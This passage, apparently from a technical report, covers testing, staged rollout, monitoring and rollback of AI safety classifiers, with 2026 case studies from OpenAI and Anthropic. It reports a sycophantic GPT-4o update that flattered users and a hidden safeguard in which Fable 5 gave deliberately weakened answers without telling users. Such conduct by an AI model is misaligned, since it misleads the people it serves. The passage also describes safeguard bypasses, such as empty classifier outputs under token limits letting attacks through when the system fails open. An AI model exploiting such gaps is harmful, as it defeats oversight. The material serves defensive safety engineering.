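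*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes similar sampling at the technology company Cisco. For each category of harm, Berlin and Swanda took 200 conversations that an automated system suspected of belonging to the category and 1,000 that it considered clearly outside it, then weighted the results by how common each kind is. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for finding rare failures in new models, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million.

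### Errors by the reviewers

Reviewers don't always agree on what is harmful. Berlin and Swanda gave annotators a detailed rule document for each category (the one on harassment is more than 300 lines long) and counted how often three of them disagreed. They then did the same with three large language models from different companies.

| Category | Not unanimous, per 1,000 conversations: people | Language models |
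|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23 | 13.5 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |

Some annotators filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of judging it against the rules. Others reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without checking the criteria. Berlin and Swanda conclude that language models can produce more consistent labels than people can. That is probably right for long rule documents, but three models can all give the same wrong label. The conversations came from HarmBench, a collection of test cases about harmful behaviour, so reviewers of ordinary traffic would probably disagree less often.

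Even a small reviewer error rate can badly distort an estimate when harm is rare. If reviewers mistakenly call 1% of harmless requests harmful, they will report about 60 harmful items in a sample of 6,000 harmless ones. The company would conclude that the update releases 200 harmful requests a day when it releases none. A second reviewer can correct most of these errors with little extra work by rechecking only the items that the first one marked as harmful.

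Reviewers can also make the opposite error and overlook a harmful request, which is harder to detect. If they miss one in five, a sample of 300 in which they find none supports an upper limit of 1.25% instead of 1%, or 250 harmful requests a day instead of 200. A company can measure how often reviewers miss harmful requests by adding known ones to their queue. It should also hide which version of the classifier flagged a request, since a reviewer who knows may defer to the classifier.

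When an update rewrites the policy, the correct label for a question can change. After a rewrite like that in Anthropic's August biology update, a question about interpreting lab results that the classifier lets through might count as a miss under the old policy but a correct decision under the new one. If reviewers label such questions under both policies, the company can tell how much of the change comes from the policy and how much from better detection.

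### Breaking down the results

In the earlier example with the security teachers, the update newly flagged as many requests as it newly released, so the statistic for all traffic is 0. For the teachers alone, it is 122, because 15,000 requests were newly flagged and none were newly released. As long as many teachers were affected, the result would still be very clear after the correction for accounts, even if each teacher's requests all changed together.

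A company can automatically compare results across languages, products and account types because it usually records them already. To find affected groups that nobody has labeled, an engineer can list the accounts with the most newly flagged requests and look for what they have in common.

When a company checks many groups, some will look bad by chance. If it checks 200 groups and flags every one whose test statistic is beyond 2, it will get about ten false alarms even if the update affects no group unusually. Raising the threshold to about 3.7 keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%, but an effect on a small group must then be larger to be detected. In the Xiaohongshu test, Wu and colleagues had about 200 accounts of each kind and treated differences of 4 to 6.6 percentage points between the two models as noise.

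Anthropic's 85% figure for the August biology update covers all its products together, so the improvement for a hospital that uses Claude through its own software may have been much larger or smaller.

### Testing on known attacks

To compare classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic used about 7,000 stored exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All of them came from red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used to train a classifier. One person's attacks tend to resemble each other, so a classifier trained on some of them would recognise the rest too easily.

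Test results can become less trustworthy if engineers also use the test exchanges to choose settings. Anthropic combined the scores of pairs of classifiers and picked the best weighting for each pair on the same exchanges it used for testing, which makes the combined results look slightly too good. Equal weights did almost as well for the best pair, so the effect was probably small.

The company should run both versions on the same attacks and list those that only the new version misses. Suppose an update catches 60 attacks that the old version missed, but misses 40 that the old version caught. Recall goes up, but if all 40 use the same disguise, anyone who knows it can now get attacks past the classifier. An engineer should read the list before approving the update, even if recall has risen.

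Anthropic reports that it checked the new biology classifier before the August release and that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Anthropic published no recall figure alongside the 85% reduction in fallbacks, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier also misses more harmful content than the old one.

### Traffic the company may not store or read

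Customers' privacy terms can prevent a company from keeping their requests or letting anyone read them. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations only from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and data from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding tool Codex. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

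A classifier test with the same gaps would miss many of the users whom a wrong flag disrupts most, including developers whose automated jobs make hundreds of requests. A shadow run can cover some of them if the terms allow it. The service can score each request with both classifiers while answering it, then store only their two decisions, along with the product and language. The company would learn how many decisions changed for these customers, but with no stored requests to label, it wouldn't know whether the changes were improvements.

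Outside researchers have even less data, since they can't see private traffic. Williams and colleagues tested how well such researchers could predict misbehaviour rates using WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent traffic. Outside researchers could therefore use WildChat to spot a large change in misbehaviour rates, but not to measure a small one.

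### What changes once the new version is in force

A shadow run records what the new version would have decided in conversations that the old version shaped. The log might contain eight flags from a student's twelve-turn conversation. But if the new version had been in effect, the first flag would have ended the answer or sent the student to a weaker model, and the rest of the conversation would have gone differently. Counting only the first flag in each conversation gives a better idea of how often users would be interrupted.

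Requests that the old version blocked but the update would allow have the reverse problem. The protected model may never have finished answering them, so a classifier that reads replies has no complete reply to judge. The company can have the model write the full answer without showing it to the user, much as Williams and colleagues did with their new models. Reviewers can then see what the update would have let through. This method covers only the next reply, because the company can't know what the user would have asked after reading it.

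A shadow run also doesn't show how people will react to the new version. Attackers are still testing their prompts against the old version, so the log contains no attacks designed to beat the new one. Legitimate users haven't yet learned to reword questions that the new version would block, or given up and left.

To see such reactions, a company has to let the new version make real decisions, preferably for a small share of users first. Xiaohongshu did this when it used its model to release accounts it had frozen by mistake. It split users at random between the new system and the old policy, and significantly more users under the new system were active each week. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the released accounts belonged to good users. It is some evidence, but fraudsters whose accounts were released could also have raised the number of active users.

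The switch from shadow mode to enforcement can fail. Before turning on the detector of fabricated content, Wu found that its launcher never loaded the file containing the setting, so the detector would have stayed in shadow mode permanently. Wu fixed that, but on the first day of enforcement the program added the detector's verdicts only after it had prepared the input for scoring. The scores were therefore exactly what they would have been in shadow mode, but the reports incorrectly showed that the verdicts had affected them.

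## Releasing an update in stages and undoing it

After the shadow run, a canary release lets the new version make real decisions on a small share of traffic. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because dangerous gases overcame the birds before they overcame people. In a staged rollout, the company then increases the share step by step and checks the results each time.

Most public guidance on staged release and rollback comes from cloud companies, where one bad update can disrupt thousands of customers. These companies put changes to settings through the same stages as new code. Amazon Web Services (2021) describes a separate release process for settings, with the same automatic rollback as its process for code. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* warns that changing a setting can activate a fault that was already in the code. It makes sense to take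 the same precaution when changing a classifier's threshold.

### A rollout step by step

The company should first choose at random which accounts get the new version, and send all of an account's requests to the same version. Otherwise a developer could have a file blocked on one attempt and accepted on the next, and flags from both versions would add up on the same account. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a related problem in which a reply from the new version may change the user's next request, which then goes to the old version and distorts the comparison.

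One way to assign accounts is to combine each account's identifier with the release's name and put the result through a hash function, which turns text into a random-looking number. Accounts with the lowest 1% of numbers get the new version, and they keep it when the share grows to 5%. The next release has a different name, so it goes to a different 1% first, and the same customers aren't always the first to encounter faults.

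Amazon releases an update first in a region with few requests, then in a busy one. This limits the damage from an outage, but it works less well for classifiers because people in one region tend to share languages and working hours. A first stage in South Korea would show little about false positives on Portuguese text.

The second step is to choose a comparison group that stays on the old version during the same hours. Google advises against comparing results before and after a release, since a Monday release would compare a working day with a weekend. The company releasing the update also has to record results separately for each version. In Google's example, an update that fails on 20% of requests runs on 5% of traffic, so it adds only 1% to the failure rate for the whole service, which might look like normal day-to-day variation.

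Before the rollout starts, the company sets limits on certain measures and stops the rollout if one is crossed. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen measures, chosen for how well they reflect problems users would notice. If the limits are too strict, engineers get false alarms and learn to ignore them. For a classifier, the measures could include the flag rate in each major language and product, the number of newly restricted accounts, and the share of requests for which the classifier returns no score. The limits on the flag rate should cover falls as well as rises, since a classifier that has stopped working may flag almost nothing.

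Software can enforce these limits. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared Google system that analyses key measures during a change, after which the release may continue, be rolled back or wait for a person. At Amazon, software has often started the rollback by the time the on-call engineer responds.

The company then waits before it enlarges the group. Amazon's first step in each region usually covers at most 10% of requests and lasts at least an hour. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. Many teams avoid starting a release on a Friday or late in the afternoon, because a fault might appear when few engineers are at work.

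Amazon and Microsoft disagree about whether waits should get shorter or longer as a rollout proceeds. Amazon waits at least 12 hours after the first region, when it knows least about the update, and at least two to four hours after each later group of regions. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises longer waits for later groups, to allow for different time zones and patterns of use. Amazon's order makes more sense for a classifier, because a small group takes longer to produce enough flags to measure. But each stage should probably last at least a full day, because people ask for different things at different hours.

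Amazon may also require a minimum number of requests, such as 100 to a particular function, before a release moves to the next stage. That is enough to find a function that crashes, but a classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic would usually flag none of those 100 requests.

Little published evidence shows how many faults staging catches. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports the navigation company Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. The estimate concerns ordinary software rather than safety classifiers.

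### How many requests a fault reaches

The exposure from a faulty update is the sum of its errors over all stages:

wrong decisions = sum over stages of (requests per day × share of traffic × days × extra error rate)

Suppose an update wrongly blocks 0.5% of requests on a service that handles 100 million a day, and the company finds the fault after six hours. By then, the update would have wrongly blocked 125,000 requests if it went to everyone at once, but only 1,250 if it went to 1% of traffic.

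The hundredfold reduction depends on the company finding the fault equally fast in both cases, which Google also assumes in its simple model. The table shows what happens when nobody notices a fault. It compares this fault with a subtle one that wrongly blocks 0.005% of requests, which raises a normal flag rate of 0.05% by a tenth.

| Stage | Share of traffic | Length | Wrong blocks, large fault | Wrong blocks, subtle fault |
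|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 2 days | 10,000 | 100 |
| Second | 5% | 1 day | 25,000 | 250 |
| Third | 25% | 1 day | 125,000 | 1,250 |
| Full release | 100% | Each day | 500,000 | 5,000 |

If the large fault goes unnoticed through the first three stages, it wrongly blocks 160,000 requests, more than it would have blocked in six hours of full release. A slow staged release without good monitoring can therefore be worse than a fast release with good monitoring.

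The error rate can also differ between stages. If the first group is made up of employees and invited customers, the update may make few mistakes on their requests and many on everyone else's. Microsoft's first regions host some of its own services and a small set of outside customers, invited to make the mix of uses more realistic.

### What a small stage can't detect

The large fault is easy to detect even at 1% of traffic. The new version would normally flag three or four requests in ten minutes, but with the fault it flags about 38. A six-hour delay would come from the company's monitoring and decision-making, not from a lack of data.

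The subtle fault is much harder to detect. In six hours at 1% of traffic, the classifier normally flags about 125 requests, and chance typically moves that count by about 11. A 10% rise adds only 12 or 13 flags, so engineers can't distinguish it from noise. At full release, the same rise would wrongly block 5,000 requests a day.

If N is the number of flags the company would normally expect, chance variation has a standard error of about √N. A rise of one tenth reaches three standard errors when:

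0.1 × N = 3 × √N, so N = 900

At 500 flags a day, that takes about 43 hours. The company would then have only a 50% chance of detecting the fault, because the actual count falls below its average about half the time. A 90% chance would require about 1,890 expected flags, or 91 hours.

These times assume that flags are independent and that the company knows the normal rate precisely. The second assumption is roughly true if the company uses the other 99% of traffic as the comparison. If flags arrive in groups of ten from the same accounts, the 43 hours become 18 days.

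A larger stage collects flags faster:

| Share of traffic | Time to 900 expected flags | Wrong blocks by then | Wrong blocks in the next six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 days | 90 | 1 |
| 1% | 43 hours | 90 | 13 |
| 5% | 8.6 hours | 90 | 63 |
| 10% | 4.3 hours | 90 | 125 |

Wrong blocks are the evidence a company uses to detect a fault, so the same number occur before detection whatever the stage size. A very small stage therefore reduces the harm from a subtle fault only after detection, while the company investigates and reacts.

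A small stage does help with a large fault, because most of the damage from such a fault happens during that delay. It makes sense to start with a small group, look for obvious failures, and enlarge the group fairly soon to look for subtle ones. Google recommends the same sequence, with a first stage that checks for clear signals such as crashes, then a larger group that gives more confidence in the results.

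The company can detect the subtle fault sooner if the old version also scores the first group's requests in shadow. If the update adds flags and removes none, it adds about 50 a day in the 1% group. Nine new flags are enough to reach three standard errors, and they accumulate in about 4.3 hours. The comparison saves less time if the update also removes many old flags.

A loss of recall is very hard to detect in a small stage. The earlier fall from 95% to 85% meant 100 fewer correct flags a day across the whole service, but in a 1% stage it would mean only one fewer a day. A canary release therefore mainly protects against false positives, and the company still needs stored attacks and labelled samples to find missed harm.

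### The error from checking repeatedly

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm during a rollout, as they do in a shadow run. If engineers stop the rollout whenever the difference exceeds about two standard errors, the chance of stopping a harmless update is 5% with one check, about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 25% with 20. If they keep checking indefinitely, they will eventually stop a harmless update.

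The simplest correction is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the checks. With a limit of three standard errors, each check has about a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, so the company can check 18 times and keep the total chance below 5%. The correction is cautious because consecutive checks share most of their data.

A sequential test allows for any number of checks. One kind works like a series of fair bets. Suppose the new version and the old one each run on a random 1% of accounts. If they flag equally often, the next flag is equally likely to come from either group. The company starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets 5% of it each time that the next flag will come from the new version:

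- If it does, the stake grows by 5%.
- If it comes from the old version, the stake shrinks by 5%.

When the versions flag equally often, the bets are fair and the average stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the stake after every flag and stop the rollout if it reaches 20, and it will wrongly stop no more than 5% of harmless updates.

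With the large fault, the new version produces 11 of every 12 flags, and the stake typically reaches 20 after about 74 flags, or 18 minutes. With the subtle fault, the stake takes about 2,650 flags to get there, or two and a half days. The company can count only the first flag from each account so that one busy account doesn't dominate the test.

Leong tested a version of the test that bets on classifier scores and compares them with a stored average. The guarantee requires the true average, but an operator can only estimate it. In simulations, false alarms occurred in 0.0% to 0.8% of runs when the test used the true average, and in 1.0% to 4.5% when it used an estimate from 500 scores. A comparison group that runs at the same time avoids this problem.

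Despite its guarantee, the betting test was slower than a simpler test when Leong gave both the same reference scores. The simpler test detected changes after an average of 27.5 prompts, and the betting test after 35.7. An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage for the betting test on weak changes, but Leong withdrew that claim after finding that the simpler test had used a smaller reference sample.

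### Two model updates that passed the checks

Two failures in 2025 show how faults can get through staged checks. Both affected the model that answers users, not a safety classifier.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the rollout on 25 April. On 28 April it began rolling the update back, which took about a day.

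A larger test group would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. A classifier update that lets more harmful requests through could pass a similar test, because users would see fewer refusals and might report that the service had improved.

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers with the wrong configuration. On 29 August, a routine change to how the service distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

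Anthropic normally tries changes on small groups first, but its evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so user reports seemed inconsistent. The share of traffic in the exposure formula can also grow without anyone deciding to enlarge a release. A later change multiplied the share of traffic affected by the routing fault by 20.

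### What a rollback can and can't undo

A rollback is quick only if the company has prepared for it. Amazon's sample checklist for reviewing a change includes the question of whether engineers can undo it without problems. Some Amazon teams replace only 5% of their machines at a time during a release, but 33% at a time during a rollback. Amazon Web Services' *Implement change* also describes feature flags, which are settings that can turn off a new function without removing the new software.

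To undo a classifier update, the company has to restore everything that produced the old decisions, including the weights, thresholds and policy text. An old probe may not work properly with a newer version of the model it protects, so it is safer to store the two as a tested pair and avoid changing both at once. Google likewise advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping tests can contaminate each other's results.

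Restoring the old version also restores its weaknesses. If the update was a response to a new attack, a rollback makes that attack work again for everyone. Microsoft describes an alternative called "rolling forward", in which engineers repair the new version during the rollout. An operator could also restore the old classifier and add a narrow rule against the attack, but would have to test that rule too.

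Some effects remain after the old version is back:

- Restrictions on accounts. Someone whom the faulty version got banned stays banned until the company reverses the decision. Wrong flags also stay in the account's history, where one more can trigger a restriction weeks later.
- Conversations on a weaker model. On Anthropic's programming interface, where a fallback can last about an hour, some users could keep getting weaker answers after the fault has gone.
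- Lost work. An automated job that stopped overnight has missed its deadline, and a weaker model may have written code that other programs now use.
- Harmful replies. If the faulty version let through instructions for an attack, the company can't take them back from the person who has read them.

In their work on risky accounts at Xiaohongshu, Wu and colleagues call both kinds of error irreversible, since a wrong penalty makes a legitimate user less active and a missed account leaves a hazard in place. Their system acts automatically only on its most confident cases. In one use, it escalated about 10% of the accounts that an earlier filter had caught, released others, and left the rest under the existing restrictions.

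A company can undo more of a faulty update's effects if it records which classifier version produced each flag. It can then find the affected accounts, remove the wrong flags and lift restrictions that depended on them. It can also let a new version block requests during the first stages of release without counting its flags toward bans, but persistent attackers in the test group then keep their accounts a few days longer.

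### When the classifier returns no answer

A classifier can also fail to produce a decision, for instance because its server crashes or takes too long. The service then either lets the request through by default, which engineers call failing open, or blocks it, which they call failing closed.

Suppose the classifier stops working for an hour on a service with 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Failing closed blocks about 4.2 million requests, nearly all of them harmless. Failing open lets about 42 harmful requests reach the model, of which a classifier with 95% recall would have caught 40. Blocking 100,000 harmless requests for each harmful one is hard to justify for ordinary misuse, but may be justified when the harmful requests seek help with a biological weapon.

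This arithmetic covers only accidental failures. If an attacker can cause the failure, failing open lets them bypass the classifier. Leong found a way this might happen with reasoning models, which write out hidden reasoning before they answer. A reasoning model used as a classifier returns an empty answer if it reaches its output token limit before answering. Software may then record a default score as if the model had judged the request.

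With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. For half of its answers to be valid, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens on harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with an attack string attached. At a limit of 80, a test with harmless prompts would therefore mostly succeed, while most of the attacks would get no valid score. Leong can't say whether the harmful content or the length and odd text of the prompts causes the difference, but either way the missing scores would be concentrated among the attacks.

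Leong recommends treating an empty answer as a failure, not as a sign that the request is safe. The service can then retry, run the previous version of the classifier, or send the request to a less capable model. It can also use a different default for each category, blocking the request when the biology classifier fails and using a fallback when the cyber classifier fails. Whatever the default, the company should count missing scores separately. Otherwise, if the service allows requests when a classifier fails, missing scores will look like passes in the flag rate.

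### Monitoring after full release

Once everyone has the new version, the company no longer has a comparison group. It could leave a few accounts on the old one, but if the update closed a security gap, those accounts would still have the gap. Instead, it can keep scoring a sample of requests with the old version for a few more weeks, without acting on those scores.

The company can also use a monitor like Leong's, which compares the last 100 or 200 classifier scores with a reference set. For every possible score, it calculates the share of scores at or below that value in each set, and it raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two shares exceeds a limit. When it used the last 100 scores, it detected a change after about 40 prompts on average.

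The delay varied a lot with the classifier. When paraphrased harmful prompts replaced the harmless ones, the monitor needed about 28 prompts to detect the change with a small classifier called DeBERTa and about 86 with Google's larger ShieldGemma. When the replacements were prompts with attack strings attached, it needed about 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. A company that replaces its classifier therefore can't assume that its old monitor will detect changes as quickly with the new one.

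These tests replaced the entire stream of prompts. When harmful prompts made up only part of the stream, their share had to be about 20% for the monitor to detect them four times out of five. Leong also simulated a method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total passes a limit. It detected harmful prompts at a share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts. In the earlier example, harmful requests are 0.001% of traffic, so even a large relative increase would be far too small for either method to detect.

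False alarms are another obstacle. When the data had not changed, the monitor still raised an alarm in 2.0% to 9.5% of streams of 500 prompts, depending on the classifier. A service with 100 million requests a day has 200,000 such streams, so even the lowest rate would mean about 4,000 false alarms a day if the company monitored every request with these settings. The company would need a much stricter threshold for raising an alarm, or a monitor that looks at far more requests at a time.

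Leong found that mixed traffic makes the problem worse, but recalibrating on a representative mixture cut the false alarm rate with DeBERTa from 23.4% to 2.6%. CUSUM raised false alarms constantly in one run with mixed traffic, while in another its false alarm rate barely changed, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results.

For long-running services, Leong recommends updating the reference regularly, because harmless traffic also changes. But if the classifier gets slightly worse every week, these updates will gradually make the decline part of the reference. An operator can reduce this risk by also keeping a fixed set of requests and scoring it at regular intervals.

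Monitoring scores works best for detecting large failures, such as a model update that shifts every score from a probe. To detect a loss of recall, the company can send its stored attacks through the live service every day. Amazon continuously runs automated tests of ordinary functions in this way and rolls back a release in progress if the tests fail.

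## What happened when AI companies changed their classifiers in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each made several changes in 2026 to what their classifiers block. Some of the blocking that annoyed users was deliberate and some was error, and outsiders often can't tell which is which. A company can end deliberate blocking by changing its policy, but it has to find errors before it can fix them.

### GPT-5.3-Codex in February

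OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February with the two-stage monitor described earlier, and sent requests that looked like high-risk cyber activity to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to Fortune (2026), paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI, citing the risk of misuse, delayed full access through its programming interface, where customers could have automated it at scale. The delay also meant that any early fault in the monitor would not affect large automated jobs.

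Before the release, OpenAI measured the monitor's recall and precision on a set of difficult cases. The model's system card mentions a fuller internal report on the safeguards, parts of which OpenAI kept private because they could help attackers. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI published only the forecast in *Cyber Safety* that rerouting would affect "a very small portion of traffic".

On 12 February, a subscriber who had been using Codex since the morning noticed that it had become much slower. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and posted part of the log in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News. The log listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had completed the reply. In a later comment, a user complained that the problem had come back even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI. The log is good evidence that another model answered,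 but it doesn't show that the flag was wrong, because it includes neither the user's request nor a classifier's score.

OpenAI began rerouting people to another model before it could notify most of them. At first, only an early test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice, and OpenAI expected the other versions to follow within days. In a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI told affected users to verify their identity to get the original model back. People who didn't know they had been rerouted had no reason to look for that remedy or report a false positive, so OpenAI also learned less about its own errors.

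*Cyber Safety* gives no cause for the wrong flags in February and no measured share of users or requests affected. Some users wrote online that a bug had flagged accounts by mistake and that OpenAI had since fixed it, but forum comments are weak evidence. Even if the forecast was right and only a very small share of all traffic was affected, that could have been most of the affected users' traffic, because the first safeguards included checks on whole accounts.

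OpenAI promised notices in every version of Codex and a move to request-level checks, but complaints continued. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) collected reports that users filed between February and April on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The classifier flagged one user who was reorganising a user interface and another who was preparing a machine-learning model for a competition. These look like errors rather than intended strictness, since neither task has much to do with security. OpenAI's staff told one user that the report would help them tune the classifier.

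Vaughan concludes that the false positive rate is high enough to affect everyday development. But a few dozen reports can't establish a rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many requests the monitor judged correctly. Vaughan also advises users to state in their project files that their work is defensive. Attackers can write the same thing, so a stated purpose will become less useful to the classifier if many people follow this advice.

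In July, Vaughan (2026) listed further complaints, including one that the classifiers for the newer GPT-5.6 had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work. The problem had therefore continued after the first round of fixes, though the list does not show whether it had become more or less common.

### Claude Opus 4.7 in April

Press reports in April described a similar rise in complaints about Claude on GitHub, from a handful a month to more than 30, around the release of Claude Opus 4.7. This count doesn't measure the error rate either, because it would also rise if more programmers started using Claude or if refusals became easier to recognise as coming from a classifier.

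Users may also have encountered a new block rather than a less accurate one. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic notes that the older Opus 4.6 had no cyber safeguards that blocked requests. Anyone who moved from Opus 4.6 to a model with such safeguards would have seen refusals for the first time, even if the classifier worked as Anthropic intended. Outsiders can't separate these explanations without the number of requests and a labelled sample of the flags.

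### The launch of Fable 5 in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to all users on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice.

The biology and chemistry classifier covered far more than its predecessors. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because the new model was good at practical laboratory science. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than software built for working with proteins did. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore decided to send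 most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

Most of the testing before launch consisted of attempts to bypass the classifiers. People in an external programme spent over 1,000 hours on attacks without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests that an outside partner sent it, whether or not they used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

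The only figure Anthropic gave for harmless requests was that, in early data, its safeguards triggered a fallback in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with an equal and independent chance of being flagged, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% per request. That is about five times the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its earlier system on Sonnet 4.5, which looked for a much narrower set of harms.

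The average also hid large differences between subjects. Silicon Canals reported that when asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease), Fable 5 handed the question to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

In a small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the pseudonymous tester seconds0 gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 questions on several subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The tester sent each question separately, with the same short instruction. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

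| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test is undated, and seconds0 warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time, but the results are consistent with the launch version.

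The overall figure of 36% blocked depends on the test's mix of subjects. Half of the questions were in biology, chemistry and medicine, and Fable 5 blocked 72% of those and none of the others. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure. If Fable 5 interrupted 72% of sessions on those subjects and no other sessions, the overall rate would stay below 5% as long as those subjects made up less than about 7% of sessions.

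With only 15 questions per subject, the finer comparisons are uncertain. The classifier blocked none of the computer security questions, which is consistent with a true block rate of up to 18%. seconds0 stresses that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten.

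seconds0 calls the result a "mis-fire", but most of it was policy, since Anthropic had announced that it would redirect most biology and chemistry requests. The way the blocks appeared is harder to explain as policy. The launch post promised an automatic answer from Opus 4.8, while seconds0, who ran the questions through a script in Claude Code, received error messages. Fallback may have been switched off in that mode. In a job where one AI agent hands tasks to others, such an error can halt the whole job, which costs the user much more than a somewhat weaker answer.

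Anthropic's launch post doesn't give the share of biology requests that the classifier redirected, or how many of those were harmless. Its figure for sessions comes from early data, and early customers may have asked about different subjects than later customers did.

### The hidden safeguard

At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models. According to Silicon Canals, this restriction drew sharper criticism than the biology blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes in a changelog entry dated 11 June, two days after launch, that a previous version described the initial form of the safeguard.

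Anthropic had intended the restriction, so this was a misjudgment about users rather than a classifier error. The correction changed what happened after a request was flagged. A company that makes a hidden action visible may therefore receive more complaints even if it flags the same requests as before.

Outsiders would have had trouble finding the restriction by experiment. A count of refusals, like the one seconds0 made, would not have included weakened answers. A tester would have needed to compare the quality of answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of partners could use.

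### The cyber classifier of 30 June

On 12 June, after learning of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day with a retrained cyber classifier.

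The new classifier covered users worldwide on Anthropic's own products from the first day. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer, but Anthropic promised to restore their access "as quickly as possible" and didn't describe the delay as a test stage.

Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies only to the reported technique, so it can't rule out a large loss of protection elsewhere. The detector that Tehabsim and colleagues repaired against one attack, for example, became worse at catching others. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is some evidence against such a loss, though only Anthropic's summary of the tests is public.

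Anthropic foresaw the extra flags on harmless coding and warned users about them, but it didn't say how many to expect.

Fable 5 had no traffic during the suspension, so Anthropic couldn't do a shadow run on the model's own requests. At the end of June, though, it should still have held up to four days of requests from before the suspension, because it had required 30-day retention of business customers' traffic on these models, partly to help it find false positives. Running both classifiers on those requests would have given an estimate of the increase. The announcement doesn't mention such a comparison.

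The same announcement proposes that companies rate a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic had found in testing that weaker models could do everything the bypass unlocked, so the bypass would score low on the first measure. The update therefore increased false positives while, if Anthropic's finding is right, adding little protection against attackers. It may still have been worthwhile if the government would otherwise have kept the model unavailable to everyone.

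### The biology rewrite in August

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier across its products with the one it had retrained on a rewritten constitution. People who asked about symptoms, lab results or school biology could expect far fewer fallbacks to another model, but professional research questions still triggered them.

By then, flagged biology requests fell back to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8, so users who were still flagged got better answers than in June. The fallback rate doesn't reflect this improvement, and it wouldn't reflect a harsher penalty for the same flag either.

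Anthropic has described the resulting 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products in testing. In September, it wrote that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine than they did at launch. Only the first description includes fallbacks on professional research.

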